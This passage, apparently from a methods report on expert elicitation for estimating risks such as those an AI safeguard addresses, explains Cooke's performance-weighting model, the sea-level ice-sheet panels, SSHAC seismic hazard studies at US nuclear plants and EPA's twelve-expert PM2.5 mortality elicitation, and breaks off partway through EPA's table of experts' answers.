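Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the calculation. For experts who give three percentiles, it goes as follows.

1. Sort the true answers into bins. An expert's percentiles divide the possible answers to each seed question into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95th percentile, and above that. Over many questions, a calibrated expert's bins should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

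2. Compute the calibration score. Let N be the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true answers in bin k and pₖ the expected share. The mismatch is T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), where an empty bin adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. Roughly speaking, it is the chance that a calibrated expert would do this badly or worse through bad luck.

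3. Compute the information score, which is the average over the seed questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ). Here rₖ is the share of the question's whole range that bin k takes up. The range covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus a margin of typically a tenth at each end. Narrow percentiles give a high score.

4. Multiply the two scores.

5. Give no weight to any expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

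6. Choose the cut-off that makes the pool score best. The analyst starts with all the experts, forms the pool and scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then drops the expert with the lowest calibration score, scores the new pool, and continues in this way. The winning pool is the one with the highest product of calibration and information.

7. Scale the remaining experts' products so that they add up to one, and use them as weights in a linear pool of the answers to the real questions.

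An expert who gives percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 on a range from 0 to 100 has an information score of 0.55. Percentiles half as far apart, at 40, 50 and 60, raise it to 1.15. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, spanning seven orders of magnitude in the 2018 panel while information scores stayed within a factor of three. Cooke designed the product of the two scores this way so that experts could not make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

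The cut-off encourages honesty because, with it in place, experts can maximize their expected weight in the long run only by stating percentiles they really believe. The theory does not determine where the cut-off should be. Step 6 typically sets it so high that only one or two experts keep any weight, so some analysts skip that step and fix the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01.

The range in step 3 also affects the tail of the pool. The analyst spreads the top 5 per cent of each expert's probability evenly between that expert's 95th percentile and the top of the range. The far tail therefore depends partly on the highest figure anyone on the panel gave, even if that person received no weight. Cooke advises using a logarithmic scale when experts think in orders of magnitude, as they would about the risk an AI safeguard removes. Using that scale also changes the shape of the tail.

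### What ten seed questions can show

Suppose two experts, D and E, answer ten seed questions each. The numbers of true answers that fall in D's four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives a T of 0.89 and a calibration score of 0.83, the highest that ten questions allow. E's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a T of 15.0 and a calibration score of 0.002. E's percentiles are half as far apart as D's, so E has the higher information score, 1.15 to D's 0.55, but D still gets 99.5 per cent of the weight.

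The table shows what would have happened if E had done better while D's results stayed the same. Adjacent rows differ by one true answer.

| Answers in E's four bins | Answers outside E's 90% ranges | E's calibration score | E's weight, with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 68% |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 44% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.014 | 3% |
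| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.5% |

A difference of four answers can change an expert's share of the weight from two-thirds to almost none. With a cut-off of 0.05, E's share falls from one fifth to zero on the fifth miss.

Luck can easily produce differences of this size. A somewhat overconfident expert, whose 90 per cent ranges contain the true answer only 70 per cent of the time, has a 38 per cent chance of missing no more than two answers out of ten, as D did, and a 15 per cent chance of missing five or more.

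One or two unlucky answers to the seed questions could change an estimate greatly. In the constructed panel on the misuse classifier, suppose C, the most alarmed expert, scores too poorly on the seed questions to get any weight, and A and B get equal weights. The pooled mean is then 0.00015 a year, and the chance that the classifier removes more than 1 per cent a year is 0.025 per cent. If A gets no weight instead, and B and C get equal weights, the mean is 0.0015, ten times as high, and the chance is 2.5 per cent, a hundred times as high.

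Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts. He defends the number as a compromise that avoids overburdening them, and argues that most panels contain such differences. This is a good reason to use seed questions to find the worst performers, but a much weaker reason to trust the exact weights given to the other experts, because scores of 0.83 and 0.31 can differ by one answer.

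### Sea level under equal and performance weights

A pilot for the 2018 study gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of weights. Nine experts from the earlier panel considered warming of 3 °C, and the table shows the ice sheets' estimated total contribution to sea level by 2100.

| Panel and warming | Weights | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 3 °C | Equal, nine experts | 58 cm | 112 cm |
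| Pilot, 3 °C | Performance, two experts | 31 cm | 72 cm |
| 2012 panel, experts' own view of warming | Performance | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2018 panel, 2 °C | Performance, eight experts | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2018 panel, 5 °C | Performance, eight experts | 51 cm | 178 cm |

In the pilot, weighting experts by performance nearly halved the median and cut the 95th percentile by more than a third. The refinement the pilot was meant to test, allowing for the tendency of extremes to occur together, had a much smaller effect. It raised the performance-weighted 95th percentile only from 72 to 79 cm.

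For the 2018 panel, step 6 would have set the cut-off at 0.399 and kept two of the 20 experts. Bamber and colleagues set it at 0.01 instead, which kept six experts from the American workshop and two from the European one. They wanted both workshops represented, and the lower cut-off reduced the pool's combined score only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480. An equally weighted pool of all 20 experts had about half the information of the two-expert pool. By Bamber and colleagues' rough conversion, the equally weighted pool's 90 per cent ranges were about twice as wide.

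After adding the contributions from the expansion of warming seawater, mountain glaciers and changes in water stored on land, they estimated a median total sea-level rise of 1.11 metres by 2100 under 5 °C of warming, with a 95th percentile of 2.38 metres. They concluded that planners should consider rises of more than 2 metres, a recommendation based on the upper tail of eight experts' pooled judgement.

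Bamber and Aspinall also asked the panel how likely it was that the recent loss of ice reflected a long-term trend rather than natural variability. With equal weights, the mean answer was about 60 per cent in both 2010 and 2012. Performance weights based on only four seed questions lowered it to 34 per cent in 2010 and 50 per cent in 2012.

### The dispute over the 84 centimetres

The experts on the earlier panel had given rates for the year 2100, which Bamber and Aspinall had to convert into a total for 2010 to 2100. They fitted a lognormal curve to the pooled percentiles for each ice sheet, added the three contributions using assumed correlations, and had the total rate increase linearly from its recent value. De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reworked the calculation in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* and found that the tail depended heavily on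 a number the experts had never given.

That number is the lowest value on each curve. An ice sheet can gain ice and lower the sea, so the curve may have to start below zero, but nobody had asked the experts where. When De Vries and van de Wal first chose the starting points that made each curve pass exactly through its three percentiles, the 95th percentile of the total rose from 84 to 117 cm, while the median stayed at 29 cm. When they started all three curves at a fall of 3 mm a year, the 95th percentile was 70 cm. All three 95th percentiles use the same experts and weights.

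They also objected to the weights. The experts disagreed widely about how fast Antarctica might lose ice, and the weighted average hid this. The pooled 95th percentiles for Antarctica were far above most of the panel's estimates, because a few experts with very high estimates had earned high weights. De Vries and van de Wal therefore gave all the experts equal weight. They fitted curves to the spread of the experts' low, middle and high answers, drew a set of answers at random, calculated the total, and repeated this 10,000 times. The median for the 95th percentile was 53 cm, and half of the results lay between 38 and 77 cm.

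Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. They corrected de Vries and van de Wal's claim that the weights used the experts' ratings of their own expertise. The questionnaire had asked for these ratings, but the analysis did not use them. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke also said that the disagreement had not split the panel into two camps with ranges that did not overlap, and that they would have gone back to the panel if it had.

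They argued mainly that the rival method amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, which performs badly. The slope of a curve that gives the value at each percentile is one divided by the density there. Averaging percentiles therefore averages the reciprocals of the densities, so the combined density is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. For 0.01 and 0.99, it is about 0.02. A value that one expert considers very unlikely thus gets a low density whatever the others think. Percentile averaging had failed the usual test of calibration in 18 of 33 panels, about the same share as in Cooke's later comparison of 49 panels.

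This does not quite describe the method of de Vries and van de Wal, who drew at random from the whole spread of the experts' answers and reported the middle result. That is closer to taking the median of the experts' percentiles than the mean. The 33 panels are still a warning, since a median reflects one expert's high tail even less than a mean does. On the shape of the curves, Bamber and colleagues explained that their software had not required them to choose a starting point, and accepted that other choices were possible. Nothing the experts believed, then, explains the range from 70 to 117 cm.

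The dispute also shows that treating experts equally can either raise or lower the upper tail. In the pilot, equal weights in a linear pool gave a higher 95th percentile than performance weights, because the pool keeps part of every expert's tail. De Vries and van de Wal's equal treatment gave a lower one, because the middle of the panel sets the result and the most alarmed experts hardly affect it. A report that says only that "all experts counted equally" therefore omits the most important choice, which is how their estimates were combined.

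### Do performance weights improve the estimate?

Cooke compares equal and performance weights in 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, with 615 experts. On the seed questions, performance weights gave the pool a better calibration score in 45 studies, a higher information score in 56 and a higher product of the two in 53. For the 2018 ice-sheet panel, performance weights raised the pool's calibration score from 0.13 to 0.94 and its information score from 0.55 to 0.93. But in a study on oil, they cut the pool's calibration score from 0.88 to 0.13.

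These comparisons favor performance weights because they use the same answers to set the weights and to score the pool. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the pool on the others. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani did this in 2014 for 62 studies, using every possible split of the questions, and Bamber and colleagues cite the results as strong support for performance weights. Cooke, who worked on such tests with Abigail Colson, reports that in the latest round, if the two kinds of weights were equally good, an advantage as large as the one observed would arise by chance about twice in ten million tries. That is strong evidence of an advantage, though not of a large one. These tests also have to leave out step 6, the choice of the best cut-off, so they do not show how well the full method works on new questions.

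Cooke also tested whether the differences between experts are real. He shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members a thousand times, which removes any lasting difference in skill, and checked where the real panel's scores fell among the shuffled ones. If experts did not differ in skill, the 58 real panels' percentiles would be spread evenly from 1 to 100 and, written as fractions, would add up to about 29. For average calibration they added up to 44, so some experts are better at this than others. But Cooke estimates that the differences could still be noise in a fifth to a quarter of the panels, and the analyst has no sure way of knowing which ones.

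Findings from outside Cooke's group are more mixed. Williams and colleagues report that Robert Clemen found performance-weighted pools more informative but less well calibrated than equally weighted ones in 2008, and that Lin and Cheng found little difference in 2009. Clemen's finding is more worrying for tail risk because a narrower, less well calibrated pool will tend to miss extreme outcomes. Clemen thought the method probably needed more than ten seed questions. Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. They also pointed out that the weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

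The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Most experts do badly enough that a short test can identify many of them. Noticing that an expert's 90 per cent ranges miss six answers out of ten, for example, does not require 1,546 judgements. Telling a good expert from a slightly better one would take far more questions than any panel has time for. Equal weighting avoids false precision about small differences in skill, but it also gives poor performers as much weight as good ones.

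In 2019, Williams and colleagues compared equal weights, performance weights and a structured group discussion on a panel that was helping to plan a clinical trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and the discussion did best. This was only one panel, but it suggests that structured discussion, as well as better weighting, can improve on a simple average.

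### Seed questions that share a cause

Step 2 assumes that the seed questions are independent. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) state this assumption in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, their reanalysis of the 2018 panel, but it often fails. For example, if eight seed questions ask for the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, a worldwide surge raises all eight answers. A calibrated expert who did not foresee that surge then looks wrong on all eight questions.

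Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated strongly correlated questions. The standard score fell below 0.05 for 14 per cent of calibrated experts when there were ten questions and for 68 per cent when there were a hundred, but the correct figure is 5 per cent. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the problem worse, because N in the formula for T grows faster than the real evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they can never provide more evidence than about 15 independent questions, however many are asked.

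The simplest correction replaces N with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If E's ten correlated questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, E's calibration score rises from 0.002 to 0.06, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and D's rises from 0.83 to 0.93. The correction cuts the ratio of D's score to E's from about 460 to 16.

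Calleo applied the correction to 45 published studies from a database that Cooke compiled with Louis Goossens. On the standard score, 75 per cent of the 453 experts fall below 0.05. That share would fall to 53 per cent if the questions in each study carried half their apparent information. Under the same assumption, the weights would change by more than 5 percentage points in 44 per cent of the studies, but the expert with the most weight would change in only 9 per cent.

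The correlation among real seed questions is harder to establish. In three studies on political violence, armed conflict and the oil market, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from about 8 to 15. If most of the true answers turn out higher than an expert expected, a single set of answers cannot show whether the expert tends to guess low or one shared event raised all the answers.

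The study on political violence also shows a weakness in step 6. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the best-scoring pool gave 98 per cent of the weight to one of them. The classical model ranks experts against each other, so it will favour the best of them even when all are poorly calibrated. Readers can't see this from the weights alone, so analysts should publish the calibration scores with them.

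The correction makes the scores fairer to the experts, but it did not make the pooled estimates more accurate in simulations. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and measured each pool's error on new questions. When all the experts kept weights in proportion to their standard scores, the error was 16 to 19 per cent lower than with equal weights. Most of that benefit disappeared when the cut-off from step 6 left only the one or two best scorers, with errors ranging from 6 per cent lower than with equal weights to 1 per cent higher. The corrected scores gave similar or slightly poorer results both with and without the cut-off.

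### Point forecasts and very large errors

Many surveys of AI risk ask for one number and average the answers. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined such averages in 40 panels that each had at least ten experts and ten seed questions and together produced 10,189 forecasts. He treated each expert's median as a point forecast and measured the error as a multiple of the true value, so a forecast of 30 for a true value of 10 has an error of 2.

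The errors have a fat tail, so a few enormous ones dominate any average. As Cooke averaged more of them, the average did not stabilize, because still larger errors kept appearing. Averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking one expert at random, and the averaged forecasts of larger panels had somewhat larger errors.

Pooling the experts' distributions and then taking the median was far more accurate than averaging the experts' medians. In 49 earlier studies, the average of the medians was off by about 1,470 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of an equally weighted linear pool and 2.2 times for the median of a performance-weighted pool. The average does worse because a single extreme estimate can dominate it. If nine experts give a median of 1 and the tenth gives 10,000, the average is about 1,001, while the median of a linear pool stays close to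 1.

The exact figures are not very reliable because, as Cooke himself notes, averages of fat-tailed errors are unstable. A few questions could account for most of the 1,470, and perhaps for the gap between 3.8 and 2.2. The measure can also penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, an estimate of 1 in 100 has an error of 9, while an estimate of 1 in a million has an error of just under 1. A method may therefore score well by ignoring high estimates, which is harmless if they are wrong but could be disastrous if a safeguard is needed because one of them is right.

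Comparing a safeguard's cost with its expected benefit still requires the mean, and the mean of a linear pool does depend on the expert who says 10,000. Cooke's results are therefore a reason to ask experts for whole distributions and to find out whether such an expert is credible.

Experts whose ranges included and missed the same correct answers as their colleagues' tended to be more accurate than the rest in panels that were well calibrated as a whole, but less accurate in poorly calibrated panels. An expert who differs from the others may therefore be the best or the worst member of the panel, and without test questions whose answers are known, the analyst can judge only by the expert's reasons.

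## Earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants: outlying experts and structured consensus

American nuclear regulators faced this problem around 1990. One expert's view of how strongly the ground shakes markedly affected the estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Strong earthquakes are so rare there that nobody could check the view against events. The dispute led to a formal method in which experts debate the evidence face to face. An integrator then draws up one probability distribution to represent the views of informed specialists as a whole.

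### Two studies of the same plants

An earthquake hazard estimate gives the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength, often stated as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. It needs two kinds of judgement. Seismicity experts map the zones where earthquakes start and estimate how often each zone produces earthquakes of each magnitude. Ground-motion experts estimate how strongly an earthquake of a given magnitude shakes the ground at a given distance.

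In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), the NRC then paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, to study 69 plant sites, and recommended that the industry do an independent study for comparison. A group of utilities funded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do that study, which covered 56 of the same sites.

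Livermore questioned its experts individually. Eleven described the seismicity, and five others each supplied several models of ground motion. Livermore then calculated the hazard for each of the 55 pairings of a seismicity expert with a ground-motion expert. EPRI grouped its geoscientists into six teams and took one assessment from each. For ground motion, it relied on a few analysts at a consulting company, who gathered information in workshops, then chose and weighted three models themselves.

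*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean hazard estimates differed significantly at most eastern sites, while the medians differed much less. Policy depended on the means, and several follow-up studies did not fully explain the gap. A working group at the US Department of Energy found that the two studies shared some experts and had broadly similar inputs. The main difference was how much uncertainty was assigned to those inputs, especially to the choice of model.

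Extra uncertainty raises the mean of a skewed distribution far more than its median, so the medians would stay close. Livermore's procedure included every individual's extreme views in the final mix, whereas an EPRI team could talk a member out of an extreme view before it answered. Livermore's *Seismic hazard characterization of 69 nuclear plant sites* (NRC, 1989) identified ground motion as the main source of uncertainty. For ground motion, Livermore used models selected by each of five experts, while EPRI used three models picked by one group.

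Sobel's tables of Livermore's later, revised estimates give the mean beside the median. These are the annual probabilities for the Arkansas plant.

| Shaking exceeds about | Median | Mean | 85th percentile | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 790 | 1 in 500 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 g | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 8,800 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 g | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 6.1 |
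| 1 g | 1 in 6,000,000 | 1 in 580,000 | 1 in 480,000 | 10.4 |

The mean rises further above the median as the shaking gets stronger. Mild shaking is common enough that records limit how much the experts disagree, but estimates for the strongest shaking rest almost entirely on judgement.

### The fifth ground-motion expert

DOE needed hazard figures for its own nuclear sites before anyone had resolved the dispute. For the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, DOE (1992) plotted EPRI's mean beside two versions of Livermore's, one with the fifth ground-motion expert and one without. The working group advised against using either study's mean curve and instead built a "pseudo-mean" from the medians and the distance between the median and the 85th percentile, which it considered more stable.

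According to one set of comments on the department's guidelines, including expert 5 still changed the pseudo-mean acceleration by 25 to 40 per cent, and the results with expert 5 were outliers that nobody should use. On a hazard curve as steep as the revised one for Arkansas, a change of that size is equivalent to multiplying the annual probability of a given level of shaking by roughly 1.6 to 2.1.

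DOE kept expert 5's input. In its guidelines, DOE reasoned that a final answer was 18 months to two years away, and that an engineering assessment based on the higher figures was less likely to need revision later. But if an assessment concluded that an existing building needed major upgrades, engineers were to repeat it without expert 5. This was sensible because ordinary assessments used the higher figures, and the decision-maker would learn, before anyone spent heavily, whether the case for spending depended on one person.

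Budnitz and colleagues describe how one outlying expert can dominate an average. Suppose four experts put the annual probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 per cent of it. They object that nobody, not even the outlying expert, would say that this mean represents the views of the field. The mean could still be a reasonable estimate of the hazard if the fifth expert has a one-in-five chance of being right, but the fact that there are five experts does not establish that.

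### What Livermore's second round changed

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts with different questions. The original questionnaire had used a standard relationship between the magnitude of earthquakes and how often they occur:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

Here N is the annual number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a sets the overall rate, and b sets how quickly the rate falls as magnitude rises. Livermore had asked each expert for a and b and for the uncertainty in each. But an expert's uncertainties about a and b are linked, because records of small earthquakes limit which combinations of the two are possible.

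Suppose, for example, that a zone has recorded one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years, and the expert thinks b is between 0.8 and 1.2. To match the records, a must be 2.2 if b is 0.8, and 3.8 if b is 1.2. The highest rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes that fits the records is then about one in 2,500 years. But a computer that draws a and b independently will sometimes combine an a of 3.8 with a b of 0.8. That combination implies a magnitude 7 earthquake every 63 years and four earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more every year, which is forty times the recorded rate. Part of the upper tail can therefore come from combinations that no expert would accept, much as the starting points of fitted curves moved the tail of the sea-level estimate.

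In the new interviews, Livermore's analysts asked instead for a median and bounds on the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, one low and one near the top of the expert's range. They showed each expert the observed record plotted beside curves based on the expert's earlier answers. Every expert's uncertainty about earthquake rates narrowed significantly, but their preferred values hardly changed. The ground-motion experts attended a workshop on recent research and then estimated the shaking at specific magnitudes and distances.

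The revised mean hazard at 0.2 g was 5 to 30 times lower than before, depending on the site. The new seismicity answers alone cut it about fivefold, and the new ground-motion answers cut it by a factor of 1 to 10. Sobel reports that the hazard was the same whether the analysts first merged the ground-motion experts' estimates into one model or used each expert's model separately.

This was strong evidence that the old means depended heavily on how Livermore had asked its questions, but weaker evidence that the new ranges were right. The interviewers had explained to the seismicity experts what was wrong with the earlier procedure, which may have encouraged narrower answers as well as more consistent ones. The largest remaining gaps between the two studies were at sites with few earthquakes and at sites on soil. A later report, *Comparison of the PSHA results*, still describes the differences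 from EPRI's results as substantial.

### An integrator who represents a community

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), made up of Budnitz and six colleagues. The committee concluded that hazard studies differ mainly because of their procedures rather than the science behind them. It also thought previous studies had divided responsibility among so many people that no one person or team could explain and defend the combined result.

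They proposed an integrator, a person or small team who takes intellectual responsibility for the combined distribution. The integrator must represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would reach if it did the study itself, but does not have to find the best model or persuade everyone to accept it. "Informed" supposes that every specialist has seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions, so a survey of current opinion would not be enough.

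Experts take different roles in this process. A proponent argues for one model. A resource expert explains a data set or a method. An evaluator weighs all the credible models against the evidence and gives a probability distribution that reflects uncertainty about which is right. The same person may be both a proponent and an evaluator, but has to set the proponent role aside when evaluating.

The committee set out four levels of study.

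| Level | How the experts take part | Who draws up the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reads the literature and relies on experience | Integrator |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and people who know the site | Integrator |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate | Integrator |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators debates and gives formal estimates | Integrator who also runs the panel's discussions |

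One study can use different levels for different questions. In the committee's example, engineers assessing a large suspension bridge in Illinois use Level 3 for a disputed question about large prehistoric earthquakes and Level 1 for everything else.

At Level 4, each evaluator gives two sets of estimates. The first is the evaluator's own best estimate and uncertainty, after hearing the proponents and the rest of the panel. The second is the evaluator's judgement of what the whole informed community's combined estimate and uncertainty would be. An evaluator who thinks the hazard is lower than most colleagues think can therefore report both that view and where the colleagues would put it. The integrator can also learn from the second set whether the panel considers itself typical of the field.

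The committee accepts that experts will rarely agree on a scientific question with this much uncertainty, and it warns integrators not to push them to. Experts can more easily agree on how to describe the field's range of views. In the committee's own workshops on ground motion, experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could have only one, but they gave remarkably similar answers when the committee asked them to divide weights among all the models.

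### Equal weights and outliers

Previous studies had often decided on equal weights before the experts met. Budnitz and colleagues want the process to justify that choice. They argue that equal weights are appropriate if the experts are equally credible, depend on shared data and models to the same degree, and form an unbiased sample of the wider community. Careful selection, shared data and long discussion are meant to create these conditions, and the integrator checks afterwards whether they have. Budnitz and colleagues expect that this check will usually support equal weights.

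The exception is an outlier, which the committee defines as an expert whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. The committee cites an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on a twelve-step scale could strike anywhere in the north-western United States. Equal weights on a panel of five would give such a view one-fifth of the total, but if only one in a hundred specialists would give it significant probability, a weight of one-hundredth represents the community better.

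In the five-expert example, cutting the outlier's weight from one-fifth to one-hundredth lowers the mean from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 50,000, but half of the lower figure still comes from the outlier.

The committee also considers an advocate who refuses to act as an evaluator and backs a single model. Suppose a panel of five has one such member, and four more specialists join, each sharing the views of a different one of the other four members. The advocate would then be one voice in nine, while each of the other positions would have two, so the advocate should get half the weight of each other member. An integrator can remove someone who persists in advocacy, under rules the panel has discussed in advance.

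Budnitz and colleagues advise integrators not to spend effort on down-weighting an expert who barely affects the answer, and note that low estimates seldom affect the mean much. This advice saves time and argument, but it also means that integrators will discount unsupported high estimates far more often than unsupported low ones, so their adjustments will tend to lower the mean.

### Objections to the integrator

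The integrator has a great deal of power, and may set unequal weights or use no weights at all. If two experts differ because only one of them thinks a piece of evidence applies to the site, the committee allows the integrator to judge how relevant the evidence is and draw a new curve between the two experts' curves. In their foreword, the sponsors say that the process will allow "essential downweighting" of an outlier who persists. One of those sponsors was the research body of an industry that would have to pay for stronger plants.

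The committee replies that the integrator is not a "super-expert" with the last word on the science. The integrator has to show the combined curve to the panel, respond to objections, and publish the experts' own curves and reasons beside it. Outside reviewers should follow the study from the start, because by the end it is too late to correct the procedure. The committee admits that they lose some independence by being so closely involved. These rules make abuse easier to detect but still leave the integrator discretion, and a reader who distrusts the combined curve has to go back to the individual ones.

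Pressure to conform is harder to detect. The committee warns that a consensus can reflect negotiation and strong personalities, and that a group can understate its uncertainty by concentrating on points of agreement. Its safeguards include interviewing experts individually before and after each group meeting, telling them that agreement is not the purpose, and having them explain a colleague's reasoning back to the colleague. In 1997 there was little evidence that this works. Nobody had yet carried out the full Level 4 process, and only one workshop had tried the committee's step-by-step procedure for combining ground-motion estimates, so the committee recommended that procedure but did not require it. The National Research Council, whose panel reviewed the work, thought its most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve a study. This also means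 that a poor facilitator can spoil one.

A more basic objection is that a faithful picture of a community's beliefs can still be wrong about the world. The committee's model criteria for choosing experts cover reputation, experience, impartiality and willingness to do the work, but not performance on seed questions. If most specialists share a mistake, a good integrator will reproduce it, and may give less weight to the one person who avoided it. The committee argues that public decisions should rest on what the whole field knows, not on the judgement of the few people who happened to be on the panel. This is a good argument where there is a field to represent. For AI safeguards, the integrator would first have to decide whether the relevant community is machine-learning researchers, biosecurity specialists or security engineers, and that choice could determine the answer.

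Hazard estimates can shift across a whole field. For new plants, the NRC once used a benchmark based on 29 existing ones, a median annual probability of 1 in 100,000 that shaking would exceed the level the plant was designed for. Using the median meant that a single outlier could hardly affect the benchmark. In 2004, preliminary work by the US Geological Survey put the figure for the same plants at 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because models of ground motion had changed. That is a larger change than many disputes between experts would produce. SSHAC results are expected to stay stable for only five to ten years, and only if no significant new information appears, so the change was not a failure of the process.

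The most practical objection to a Level 4 study is its cost, since it needs a panel, several workshops, data for every member and continuous review. The committee thinks most questions do not justify this expense. It says a single integrator can handle even the most complex questions, though with somewhat less confidence in the result.

### Use in current nuclear regulation

Federal rules require anyone choosing a site for a nuclear plant to address uncertainty in the earthquake the plant must withstand, through a suitable analysis such as a probabilistic hazard study. The NRC published the committee's recommendations in response to that requirement. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) then reviewed experience from actual Level 3 and 4 projects, and the NRC later issued practical guidelines for studies at those levels.

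The sponsors of the two rival studies have also worked together. The NRC, DOE and EPRI produced a joint model of where and how often earthquakes start in the central and eastern United States. According to the NRC, the project followed the SSHAC guidelines and tested the model at seven sites. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that the model should generally give a higher probability of a given level of shaking than the models it replaced. The risk also depends on a plant's design, so a higher hazard does not by itself mean that the plant is unsafe.

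*Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Munson, Ake and colleagues, 2021) compiles the hazard at each plant site, and the NRC continues to review new information. The NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* lists documents for individual sites issued as recently as September 2025, along with a Level 2 SSHAC study. Updating an accepted model often requires less than a full panel. One such project used a Level 2 study with some Level 3 activities added. Engineers are now discussing whether developers of new reactors could do even less, basing their applications on the Geological Survey's national hazard model and a smaller site study.

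## Deaths from fine-particle pollution: keeping twelve experts separate

In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had twelve scientists estimate how many deaths cleaner air would prevent. It then calculated the benefits of a new pollution limit using each scientist's answer separately, rather than combining the answers into a single distribution as the integrator in an earthquake study does when the field is divided.

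### What EPA asked

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. Prevented deaths made up 85 to 95 per cent of the monetary value of benefits in EPA's main studies of air-pollution rules. The total therefore depended mostly on one uncertain number, the fall in mortality for a given fall in PM2.5. In 2002, the National Research Council advised EPA to use formal expert elicitation for such numbers when the data were limited or conflicting.

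EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006), written by the consultancy Industrial Economics, describes an elicitation in which each expert estimated the percentage by which annual deaths among American adults would fall if average PM2.5 fell permanently by 1 microgram per cubic metre (µg/m³). The United States then had about 2.4 million deaths a year, so a 1 per cent fall meant roughly 24,000 fewer deaths a year.

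The consultants asked the 32 most-published authors in the field to nominate experts, and 25 replied. The nominations produced nine panelists, most of them epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations. To balance the panel, the consultants added three people from a list of toxicologists and medical researchers supplied by the Health Effects Institute, a research body. Eight people on the list or in the first round of invitations declined, mostly because of the time involved.

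The experts received more than 150 papers, and most attended a workshop on the evidence. Two interviewers then spent about eight hours with each expert. They asked for evidence for and against the expert's position, plotted the answers as a curve, and converted them into a number of deaths nationwide that the expert could compare with deaths from smoking. At a second workshop, the experts saw one another's answers without names. Four then made revisions, but only one changed any percentiles.

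The consultants decided against seed questions because they doubted they could write ones equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists. Without seed questions, they could not weight the experts by performance.

### Twelve answers and two kinds of doubt

The table gives the estimated percentage fall in mortality where PM2.5 starts at 12 µg/m³. The letters are EPA's and don't refer to the experts in the earlier examples.

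| Expert | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that PM2.5 causes deaths | Do the percentiles include doubt about causation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 95% | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 98% | No |
| C | 0.40 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| D | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 95% | No |
| E | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 99% | No |
| F | 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 100% | Yes |
| G | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 70% | No |
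| H | 0 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 90% | Yes |
| I | 0.38 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 95% | No |
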